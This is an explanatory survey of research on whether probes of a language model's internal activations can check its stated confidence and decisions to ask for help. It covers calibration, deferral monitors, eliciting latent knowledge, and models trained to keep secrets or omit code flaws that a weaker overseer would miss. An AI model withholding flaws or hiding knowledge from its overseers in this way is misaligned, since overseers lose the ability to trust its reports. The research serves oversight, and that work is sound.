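A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The *cosine similarity* of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the probe for accuracy and the probe for stated confidence stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the two probes had essentially nothing in common.

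Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still pick up related signals. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only one will give the same predictions as a probe that reads only the other, even though their weights are perpendicular. Because a single pair of directions can mislead, Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, which is close to the 79 degrees that random sets would give.

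They then tested whether the direction for stated confidence controls what the model writes. As in the Gemma 3 27B abstention study, they pushed the activations towards higher or lower confidence, but they did it while the model was stating its confidence. On mathematics problems, this moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 23% to 99%. They then used the accuracy probe to set how far to push on each question. Calibration error fell from 35 points to 3 for Mistral, from 15 to 4 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 36 to 11 for Qwen.

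Miao and Ungar conclude that miscalibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The steering experiment shows that the model's stated confidence has an internal cause that researchers can adjust. It doesn't show that the model had been using the accuracy signal, since the probe supplied the estimate and the steering made the model state it.

When the model only rated its chances, the directions for confidence and accuracy in its activations were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When a joint prompt asked it to rate its chances and then solve the problem, the directions were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that signs of effort get mistaken for engagement. But they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning, so the instruction to solve the problem may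 have caused the reversal.

### Before and after the model answers

An overseer would want to know about a model's doubt before it acts, but some of that doubt may arise only during the work. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) compared confidence before and after answering in five open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model stated its chance of success, answered the question, then stated how likely its answer was to be right. Kale also fitted probes at both points on 60% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

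| Subject | Probe ranking before answering | Probe ranking after answering | Reduction in calibration error from using the probe, before | Reduction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Logic | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The last two columns compare the probe with the model's stated confidence at the same moment. In factual recall and logic, the probe roughly halved the calibration error. In mathematics, it hardly reduced the error before the answer, perhaps because a model that hasn't started a long calculation has little information about how it will go.

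Kale then trained a predictor to estimate the later probe's output from the activations before the answer. This raised the early ranking score from 0.70 to 0.73 for facts, from 0.63 to 0.70 for logic and from 0.63 to 0.65 for mathematics. The predictors worked on new question sets within the same subject, but much less well on other subjects. An overseer who trained a probe on bug fixes and applied it to database migrations might have the same problem.

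The forecasting model, by contrast, had largely settled its confidence before it reasoned. A probe at the end of the prompt already scored about 0.76 at ranking forecasts. The researchers also made a 32-billion-parameter version answer immediately, without reasoning. Its average confidence in each question was nearly the same as when it reasoned at length, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and on 67% of questions it gave the answer it most often reached with reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only about two points. A long, careful-looking argument from such a model is therefore poor evidence that it has reconsidered its confidence.

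*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces how a model produces the number it gives for its confidence after answering. The researchers disrupted the activations of the answer, which disturbed the model's stated confidence, and then restored the original activations one position at a time. Restoring a position just after the answer brought back part of the original confidence, restoring the next position brought back almost none, and restoring the position where the model produces the number brought back nearly all of it. They interpret this as evidence that the model stores an assessment near the answer and retrieves it when it has to write the number, though they allow that other mechanisms may contribute. If that is right, stated confidence draws on an assessment the model has already made of its answer, but that assessment can still predict errors less well than a probe does.

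### Token probabilities and semantic entropy

Unlike probes, two other internal confidence signals don't need labelled examples. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these signals with stated confidence in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

For eight tasks with fixed answer options, confidence was measured from *logits*, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next piece of text. To turn logits into probabilities, one raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If options A, B and C have logits of 3, 2 and 0, the exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. A model that picks A has a logit-based confidence of 0.71.

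This works badly for free text, because "Glasgow" and "It was Glasgow" divide the probability between them although they mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy* avoids the problem by measuring disagreement in meaning. The model answers the same question several times, another model groups the answers that mean the same, and the entropy is

−Σ p(g) log p(g),

where p(g) is the share of group g. Suppose five answers are "Glasgow", "It was Glasgow", "Glasgow, in Scotland", "York" and "Liverpool". The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95. Counting every wording as a separate answer would give 1.61, which exaggerates the model's doubt. If all five answers meant Glasgow, the entropy would be 0. Zhang and colleagues used a variant that weights each answer by its probability, with five answers per question on two tasks.

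They found that logit-based and stated confidence were only weakly correlated across individual questions. Within a combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation averaged 0.135. It rose to 0.48 when they averaged confidence over each combination, but the lower figure matters more for oversight because an overseer has to decide about individual cases. Stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.29 in models trained to follow instructions and 0.19 in the base models they were built from.

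One cause is that many models gave almost every answer a score near the top of the scale. Scores that were more spread out tracked the logits better but could still be much too high. Zhang and colleagues compare stated confidence to a lossy channel, which passes on only some of the internal information.

Logits should not be treated as the truth about a model's confidence. In Miao and Ungar's results on mathematics problems, token probabilities had calibration errors of 68 to 75 points across three models, far larger than the errors of the models' stated confidence. Semantic entropy can also mislead, since a model that repeats the same misconception five times has an entropy of 0. When a model's stated confidence disagrees with one of these signals, the signal may be wrong.

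### How far the number depends on the wording

Models' stated confidence is also inconsistent across response formats. Ghosh and colleagues had five Qwen models express their confidence on the same questions in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing under fixed penalties. Before the experiment, they set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing.

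| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

Part of the problem was that 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher. The models were small, and a model's choice to pass also depends on how it handles penalties. Even so, an overseer who switched from numbers to labels would have worried about quite different cases.

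Models that report their confidence more accurately also report it more consistently. Meyer and colleagues tested models on trivia and found that their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well. When they kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, the number moved by an average of 0.04 to 0.08. At a threshold of 0.80, these shifts reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions. In the payment example, where the threshold is 0.95, a shift of 0.05 equals the full distance from the threshold to certainty.

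Zhang and colleagues found that putting criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the logits. Telling the model to reflect the probabilities in its final layer didn't significantly strengthen the link. Removing the question about confidence left accuracy unchanged, so asking for a number doesn't seem to make answers less accurate.

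*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a study of hedging in ordinary language, appears to reach a different conclusion about the wording of prompts. It tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Another model rated how decisive each claim sounded, and this rating was compared with how consistently the first model repeated the claim over 20 further samples. A score of 1 means that decisiveness always matches consistency, and a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Without special instructions, the models scored about 0.5 or less. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the score by up to 0.2, but the exact wording of the request made little difference on average.

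The two findings are compatible because two prompts can produce equally good matches on average while producing doubt about different questions. Ghosh and colleagues compared the answers question by question. Liu and colleagues also raised the scores further with longer prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence, so wording has some effect even by their measure.

The paper also reports that two established methods for making a model's confidence match its accuracy made its hedging a much poorer match for the consistency of its answers. With one of them, GPT-4o-mini's score for this second match fell from 0.57 to 0.21 on a set of factual questions. Improving calibration can therefore make a real model's hedging less faithful to an internal signal.

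### What a successful probe may be reading

Suppose a model writes changes to a payment system, and half of those involving currency conversion fail. The model must represent that a change involves currency conversion to write the code, but it may never have connected this with failure, and may sincerely put its chance of success at 0.97. A probe trained on the model's activations, with past results as labels, would learn the connection and give 0.50. It would get the failure rate from the labels and only the topic from the activations.

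*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's activations contain private information about its own correctness. One probe uses the model's activations to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. A second probe makes the same prediction using the activations of a different model that has read the same question. If the second probe does as well, the signal probably comes from the question and not from anything private to the first model.

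On full test sets with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on other models' activations usually predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well as probes trained on its own. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. With 80% agreement, a probe that perfectly predicted model B's success would also be right about model A 80% of the time, without any information from A. This overlap could hide knowledge that A has about itself.

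Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage of about 5%. In mathematics, they found no advantage. The factual advantage grew in the deeper layers, which is consistent with the activations there reflecting whether the model has recalled the fact. So models seem to have some private information about their own reliability, but much less than a probe's overall accuracy suggests.

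The signal from internal states also shrinks in other comparisons. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted correctness from the start of a model's reasoning, before it had answered. Token probabilities and simple features of the question scored 0.68 at ranking cases, and adding the activations raised this by about 0.05. The paper then compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, so that differences in difficulty couldn't help the prediction. Over 237 pairs, a probe picked the right attempt 71% of the time. An overseer could have gotten that information by reading the text, since a simple word-based classifier given the same 48 tokens picked the right attempt 76% of the time.

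Xi and colleagues found the same weakness in their probe. When they compared right and wrong answers to the same question, its ranking score fell to 0.65 in one model and 0.64 in the other, no better than counting how often each answer came up. The probe mainly distinguished questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't. In a payment system, such a probe might show that changes to refunds are risky for this model, but be little help in determining whether a particular change contains a bug.

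The signal may stop tracking correctness during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe after the first turn, froze it, and followed its output after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output moved with whichever answer the model kept. Such a probe may partly measure the model's commitment to an answer, which Kumaran also found in stated confidence.

An overseer who only wants to predict failures can still use such a probe. But a low calibration error concerns only accuracy, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for a belief, so the gap shows little about honesty.

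### Doubt that doesn't reach the page

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives a clear example of an internal signal that didn't reach the output. Probes could detect from a model's activations that it was computing with corrupted input, but its stated confidence depended on whether the final output looked plausible, not on the state of the computation that produced it. The paper attributes this failure to later layers not using the information, and warns that being able to decode a model's internal state doesn't guarantee being able to predict its behaviour.

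In a similar test of written reasoning, the forecasting researchers removed one news article at a time from the model's prompt and checked whether the forecast and the reasoning changed. The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt, so a reader comparing the explanations would not have noticed that the missing article had influenced the forecast.

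They also inserted a misleading article into each of 489 questions. Here the model acknowledged the influence much more often. It adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

Across both experiments, shifts in a correctness probe had a rank correlation of 0.57 with shifts in the stated forecast. The correlation between the forecast and the reasoning text in the removal experiment was lower, at 0.22. In the 107 silent cases, the probe still moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time. The researchers therefore call the probe a "lie detector".

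That name is too strong. The model stated its forecast as a number, so it openly reported the change that the probe tracked. Its reasoning omitted the reason for the change, though this was measured by textual similarity, which can miss a small change of emphasis. The model also may not have represented the article as the cause of its forecast, just as people often can't tell which of several news stories shaped their opinion.

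A mismatch between a probe's output and a model's statement is ambiguous in the same way. To establish concealment, researchers would have to show that the model uses the signal the probe detects as its own estimate, and that its statement diverges from that estimate when it has something to gain.

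## Whether a probe can check a decision to ask

An overseer can use a probe without knowing whether its output is the model's credence. Whenever the model is about to act without asking for help, ordinary code could compare the probe's output with a threshold. If the output is too low, the code holds the action back and sends it to the overseer. In the payment example, the model writes 0.97 and decides to go ahead, but the probe gives 0.75, so the overseer sees the change first.

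### How many alarms would be right

A competent model is right to act alone most of the time, so even a good probe will raise many false alarms. Suppose the payment model makes 10,000 changes without asking, and it should have asked first on 200 of them. If a probe catches 80% of those 200 changes and also flags 5% of the other 9,800, it produces 160 correct flags and 490 false alarms. The overseer receives 650 changes, of which about one in four needed attention, and never sees the 40 that the probe missed.

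To see whether the check is worthwhile, suppose again that an error is a loss of 20 and a question is a loss of 1. The 200 changes have a 0.80 chance of success and the rest have a 0.99 chance. Each correct flag then reduces the expected loss by 4 − 1 = 3, and each false alarm increases it by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In total, correct flags reduce the loss by 480 and false alarms increase it by 392, a net reduction of 88. A perfect check would reduce it by 600.

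The overseer can choose a different threshold. The table shows the same probe at three thresholds, assuming that its outputs for the two groups of changes follow bell curves of equal width.

| Share of the 200 caught | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 1% | 112 | 98 | 53% | 258 |
| 80% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% | 88 |
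| 95% | 20% | 190 | 1,960 | 9% | −998 |

The strictest threshold saves the most, although it misses almost half of the cases. The result also depends on how common those cases are. If the model should have asked about only 100 of the 10,000 changes, the middle threshold would lose 156. The check saves much more when the doubts are large. If the 200 changes had only a 50% chance of success, each correct flag would save 9, and the middle threshold would save 1,048 overall.

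Given one change that needed the overseer and one that didn't, this invented probe would rank them correctly 96% of the time. Many signals researchers have measured score closer to 70%. A probe that scored 71%, with the same false-alarm rate of 5%, would catch only about 39 of the 200 changes, and the check would lose 275.

A probe may also do worse at checking these decisions than it did in testing, because the check covers only the actions the model takes without asking. If the model already asks whenever its internal signal shows doubt, the signal will show no doubt about any of those actions. The check is useful only when the model has information about its likely failure and doesn't act on it.

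### Handing uncertain steps to a larger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar check in which the helper is a larger model. The agent uses a small, cheap model by default and a large, expensive one for difficult steps. At each step, the small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action, and the program computes a measure of uncertainty from the probabilities of the words in that action. If it exceeds a threshold, the program discards the proposal and the large model chooses the action.

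One of the measures is *perplexity*, which is calculated from the probabilities the small model gave to each piece of its text, so the model doesn't have to state its confidence. Perplexity is 1 if every probability is 1, and rises as the probabilities fall. For example, an action made of three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a perplexity of (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8)^(−1/3) = 1.41.

To choose where to measure uncertainty, Piatrashyn and colleagues recorded 2,411 steps that a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters took in a simulated household. They chose to measure it from the action because the three measures they considered gave wrong steps higher uncertainty than right ones 68% to 71% of the time when computed from the action, and 60% to 68% of the time when computed from the reasoning. They set the threshold to give a chosen average number of calls to the large model, so it does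 not reflect the chance of success at which asking is worthwhile.

Piatrashyn and colleagues report that handing over about 15% of decisions to a larger model can match the larger model's performance. When perplexity was used to choose which steps to hand to GPT-5.2, the agent completed 80.8% of the household tasks, compared with 68.3% for the small model alone and 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone. But the agent also completed 77.0% with random handovers at about the same rate, so about 70% of the gain came from letting the larger model make some of the decisions, regardless of which ones. In a second environment, a grid of rooms and obstacles, success rose from 85.5% to 95.0% with perplexity and to 93.0% with random handovers.

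The experiment shows that such a trigger is practical, but it is weak evidence that the trigger finds the right moments. The labels are also a problem, because the environment doesn't reveal whether an intermediate step was right. The researchers had GPT-5.2 judge the steps instead, and it marked 856 of them as wrong for reasons such as going round in circles. The ranking scores therefore measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which could miss the same mistakes as any other overseer.

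### Why predicting failure isn't enough

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested whether uncertainty shows where help is useful. They recorded 1,864 runs by two open-weight agents in three environments: a set of simulated phone apps, a simulated household and an online shop. They then went back to every step except the last, gave the agent help, and let it continue to the end. They did this with four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect, criticism from a checker, the next action from a stronger model, and advice based on earlier failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, which they could compare with what the agent achieved unaided.

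In the app environment, 14 measures of uncertainty together distinguished failing runs from successful ones moderately well, with ranking scores of up to 0.73 for an agent built on Gemma and 0.71 for one built on Qwen. But the measures that did this best were not the best at finding the steps where help worked. Li and colleagues ranked the measures by each ability, and the two rankings correlated at −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen.

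The probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own step was right matched the moments when advice was useful better than any other measure did, but the match was still poor. Within a failed run, its typical correlation with the benefit of advice at each step was only 0.15. It was also one of the worst measures at detecting failure in Gemma, and in Qwen it had a slight tendency to be higher when the model failed.

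By the time the signal appears, it may be too late to prevent a likely failure. A payment agent might be most uncertain when it runs the final tests, even though its choice of data format an hour earlier had already made the change unworkable. Li and colleagues had a judge look for the first error in each run that help could rescue. That error tended to be in the last third of the run, but help was most effective in the middle.

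Help can also spoil a run that was going well. In the app environment, every kind of help lowered the score when given at a random step of a successful run, on average by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. The base-rate example assumed that the overseer never breaks a good change. If the overseer broke 5% of them, the loss from each false alarm would rise from 0.8 to about 1.8. At the middle threshold, the total loss from the 490 false alarms would then be about 880, far more than the 480 saved by the correct flags.

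Li and colleagues used the recorded endings to train a monitor that estimates at each step how much help would improve the final score. It intervenes only if the estimate reaches a threshold, which they chose to limit how many successful runs it disturbs. They also tested ReDAct's trigger on the same runs. The table gives each method's scores out of 100 when it decided during the run and could intervene once.

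| Environment and agent | No help | ReDAct's trigger | Trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps, Gemma | 69.0 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| Apps, Qwen | 65.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| Household, Gemma | 74.5 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| Household, Qwen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| Shop, Gemma | 66.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| Shop, Qwen | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

ReDAct's trigger made a large difference only for Qwen in the household setting, where intervening once in every run did almost as well, at 69.0. The comparison is a little unfair to ReDAct, because the original can call the larger model many times in a run. But the trained monitor also did well when all the methods gave the same kind of help.

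The monitor's score also depended on its training target. For Gemma in the app environment, Li and colleagues tested a monitor that could review a finished run before intervening. It scored 73.4 when trained on the measured effect of help, but 69.3 when trained on whether the run failed, and the lower score was hardly better than with no help. The gap was smaller when the monitor had to decide during the run, with scores of 73.6 and 72.5 respectively.

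These results support using internal signals rather than stated confidence. Gemma stated a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps, and a monitor that used only stated confidence achieved at most about a third of the trained monitor's gain in the app environment. But training the monitor required knowing what would have happened with and without help at each step, which overseers rarely know. Developers of a payment model could get this information by re-running changes in a safe copy, but they would have to repeat the work for each new kind of task, agent and helper.

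### Where the labels come from

A probe avoids one part of the ELK problem because fitting it doesn't change the model, unlike rewarding the model for its requests. If nobody trains the model on the probe's output, gradient descent doesn't reward hiding information from the probe.

However, developers still have to train the probe on cases that somebody can judge and label, and hope it will work on the others. The probe is a very simple version of the reporter in the vault example, since it takes a network's internal state and outputs an answer to a question about it.

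In the example of 1,000 training cases, a probe that picked up the model's own estimate of failure would fit the labels perfectly, and so would one that picked up its prediction of a reviewer's objections. Only the first would flag the 50 harder changes that the model estimates may fail but expects a reviewer to accept.

A probe's simplicity gives some protection here. Because a probe is just a weighted sum of activations, it can't compute what a reviewer would think, and it can pick up the reviewer's view only if the model already represents it. But a model that has learned from reviewers' feedback probably represents it.

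Labels based on outcomes don't depend on a reviewer's opinion, but failures that nobody discovers can't be labelled this way, so the overseer has to trust that the probe generalises to them.

Some evidence suggests that a probe's ranking of answers may transfer to new tasks better than its probabilities do. Xi and colleagues fitted their probe on trivia questions and applied it to competition mathematics. The probe still separated likely successes from likely failures, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the model was right. An overseer who kept a threshold of 0.95 would then ask for help too often or too rarely, and would need labels from the new task to find out which.

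### From easy cases to hard ones

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built a test of this kind of generalisation in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained models to answer true-or-false questions correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, and to make a systematic mistake if the name was "Bob". Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 33 + 44 = 87 true, although the answer is 77. They made 96 such models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions.

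The most demanding test was to fit a probe on the easiest quarter of each question set with Alice's name and apply it to the hardest quarter with Bob's. The probe would reproduce Bob's mistakes if it tracked the model's output, and give Alice's answers if it tracked the model's knowledge.

The best method reached a ranking score of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. Probes that reproduced Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes fitted to correct labels on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the difference between them. That share ranged from 40% for science questions to 92% for judging the tone of reviews, and was 49% for subtraction.

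Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer whatever the model output, but some probes on later layers tracked the output instead. The correct answer and the output are the same on Alice's questions, so the labels for those questions couldn't be used to tell which one a probe had learned. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where probes worked almost as well on familiar questions as they did at the best layer, which required no labels from Bob's questions.

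They also tried a check that doesn't need correct answers. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from the usual pattern. With the best probes, this separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average score of 0.95. An overseer could use the same approach to flag payment changes that the model seems to have handled unusually. But the name "Bob" switched these models into a different way of answering, whereas a payment model that reports the overseer's doubts might do so in every case, easy or hard, so the trusted cases would contain the same pattern as the others.

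This result is encouraging because the worst case from the vault example didn't happen. Probes fitted on questions people could check mostly found the truth on questions where the model gave false answers. But the test is much easier than the real problem. Bob's mistakes follow simple rules that the researchers added with light training, and the best probe's recovery fell from 76% to 69% when they retrained all the weights. The hard questions were also harder versions of the same task, whereas a payment system may fail in a way that no earlier change did.

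### Finding knowledge without labels

If labels are the weak point, a method that doesn't need them would help. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed one, *contrast-consistent search*, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No".
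2. Record the model's activations for each version, and subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions or all the "No" versions. This removes most of the difference due to the words themselves.
3. Fit a probe that turns each set of activations into a probability that the answer is true. Call these probabilities p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No".
4. Choose the weights that minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

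(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. By itself, it would allow the probe to give 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0.

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
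| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Across ten sets of questions and five models, the method answered 71.2% correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were 67.2% correct, and a probe fitted with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy didn't drop. That suggested the method was reading something more stable than the model's output.

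The method works better for settled facts than for uncertain claims. In the second row of the table, the probabilities are perfectly coherent and could reflect an honest credence of 0.8 that a payment change will work, but the loss would be lower if the probe gave 1 and 0. Minimizing the loss therefore favors exaggerated confidence, and the overseer would need another way to turn the probe's output back into a usable probability.

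A deeper problem is that any feature that divides the questions into two groups can achieve a loss of zero, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved. Suppose a feature h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and let p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The feature could be whether a payment change is correct, but it could equally be whether an engineer submitted it on a Tuesday.

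The proof shows that such probes exist, and the experiments show that the method sometimes finds them. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance, and many probes had learned to detect which word was added. Two other label-free methods failed in the same way. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that contrast-consistent search relies on the model's knowledge being the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

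Another of their experiments is closer to the human simulator. They described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each film review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a further test, the prompt described only Alice's general views, but almost half of the probes still learned to predict her opinion on the relevant texts. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

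Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will remain hard to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates, even with later label-free methods. An overseer could be such a character, because a helpful model has good reason to keep track of its overseer's opinions.

The quirky models also cast doubt on the main advantage of fitting a probe without labels, which is that developers can use hard cases too. Mallen and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted on all the questions. However, the method rarely followed the model's false output, and its results on familiar questions were a good guide to how it would do on Bob's questions.

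### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a stronger test than consistency between a statement and its negation. Their method searches for a complete set of labels that make sense together. It scores each set by

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two. To measure mutual predictability, the method hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same sum that are both marked as correct. The search starts with eight or so random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and usually keeps a change only if the score improves. The researchers then train the model on the labels it has produced.

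Requiring labels to predict one another rules out features like "Banana" in most cases, because the model could not infer the hidden labels from the meaning of the texts. The results were far better than those of contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Labels that predict one another | Training on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
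| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The reference labels for the last task came from individual annotators, so they were less reliable than those for the other tasks. On another task, guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man, people were right about 60% of the time and the method about 80%.

The results on misconceptions and blog posts are evidence against a simple human simulator. A model that labelled claims as most people would should do badly on misconceptions, and one that imitated the annotators would be right about 60% of the time on the blog posts. But a well-informed expert's labels would predict one another as well as true labels do. In the payment example, the model could label each change by whether it would pass a thorough reviewer's inspection. Those labels would look coherent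 but miss every fault that the reviewer would miss.

The method can also only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this preference, and its labels were no better than chance. "This code is correct" is probably a prominent concept for a language model, but "I am likely to get this wrong" may not be, because the training text describes other people's mistakes and contains nothing about the particular model that training will produce.

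Wen and colleagues didn't test that, and all their labels were verdicts without probabilities. Their method also produces a newly trained model instead of probing the original one. An overseer could use the new model as a second opinion on a payment change, but its uncertainty wouldn't show what the original model had represented when it decided not to ask.

### Models trained to keep something back

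The quirky models were trained to give false answers but not to keep a secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information and deny having it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third answered questions as if it knew whether the user was a man or a woman. A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret.

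Tools for reading the models' internal states helped the auditor in most settings. One tool translated activations from the middle layers into the words they made likely, and another split the activations into features with short descriptions. But when the user asked a model directly about its secret, starting the model's reply for it worked better than these tools. This method let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time without looking inside the model when the secret was the encoded instruction or the user's gender.

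According to Cywiński and colleagues, a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, so the activations at that moment may not contain it. A payment model deciding whether to ask for help could likewise go ahead out of habit, without assessing the change. A probe would then have little to detect, and the overseer might do better to have the model first consider what could go wrong, and read the activations while it does so.

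They also found that such a test can easily mislead. In an earlier draft, they trained two of the model types almost entirely on examples related to the secret. This left traces throughout the activations and made one of the secrets unrealistically easy to read. The effect shrank when they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

The hidden knowledge in these models was fairly easy to extract, so a method that succeeds on them might fail on a model that hid things better. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, set out three requirements for a more demanding test:

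- *Selectivity*: the model withholds only what its overseer would fail to find.
- *Robustness*: it keeps withholding when people try to get the information out.
- *Retention*: it still has the knowledge, so a failure to extract it isn't just a loss of ability.

They built a code-reviewing model that meets these requirements reasonably well. It reports the flaws that a weaker overseer could find and omits the others, much as a human simulator would. This behaviour persisted when they questioned the model and through most of the brief retraining they tried, but longer retraining eventually stopped it.

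The model is an imperfect stand-in for a human simulator. The researchers divided the flaws into easy and hard by category, so it may have learned which categories to leave out without estimating what its overseer could see. The withheld flaws also appear in its written reasoning, where anyone with access could read them. Finke and colleagues left methods that read internal states for later work, so nobody yet knows whether a probe would find what this model withholds.

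All of these models hid facts: the right answer to a sum, a secret word, a flaw in some code. None of the experiments tested whether a probe can recover hidden uncertainty. Facts are easier to test because researchers can check the probe's output against them, while it would be much harder to establish how confident a model was. The studies of deferral did test signals of uncertainty, but on models that nobody had trained to hide it.

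A version of the quirky models could combine the two. Researchers could train a model so that when the prompt mentions Alice, it asks for help whenever it is unsure, and when the prompt mentions Bob, it goes ahead regardless. They could then fit a probe on Alice's easy tasks and test whether it identifies the hard tasks in Bob's prompts on which the model should have asked for help. They could determine which tasks those were from the model's success rates over many attempts, though these rates measure the model's reliability and not its belief about its reliability.

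### Training the model to state the probe's number

Overseers who use a model through a text interface can't read its activations, so only people who run the model themselves can do this kind of check. To get around this, Xi and colleagues trained a model on answers in which their probe's estimate replaced the model's own stated confidence. The trained model gives the better estimate in its text, so the probe is no longer needed after training.

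Because the probe was poor at telling right from wrong answers to the same question, they also tried giving every answer to a question the same confidence, the probe's average over 20 attempts. On new sets of questions, this lowered the calibration error slightly further, from 0.113 to 0.099. Training the model on similar answers with their original confidence left it nearly as badly calibrated as before, so the improvement came from the probe's numbers.

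For an overseer who only wants better confidence estimates, training the model to match the probe is an easy way to get them, and it needs labels only once, to fit the probe. But the model also picks up whatever the probe has learned, including any tendency to follow a reviewer's opinion on cases that nobody can judge. Once developers have used a probe as a training target, they also can't rely on it as an independent check of that model.
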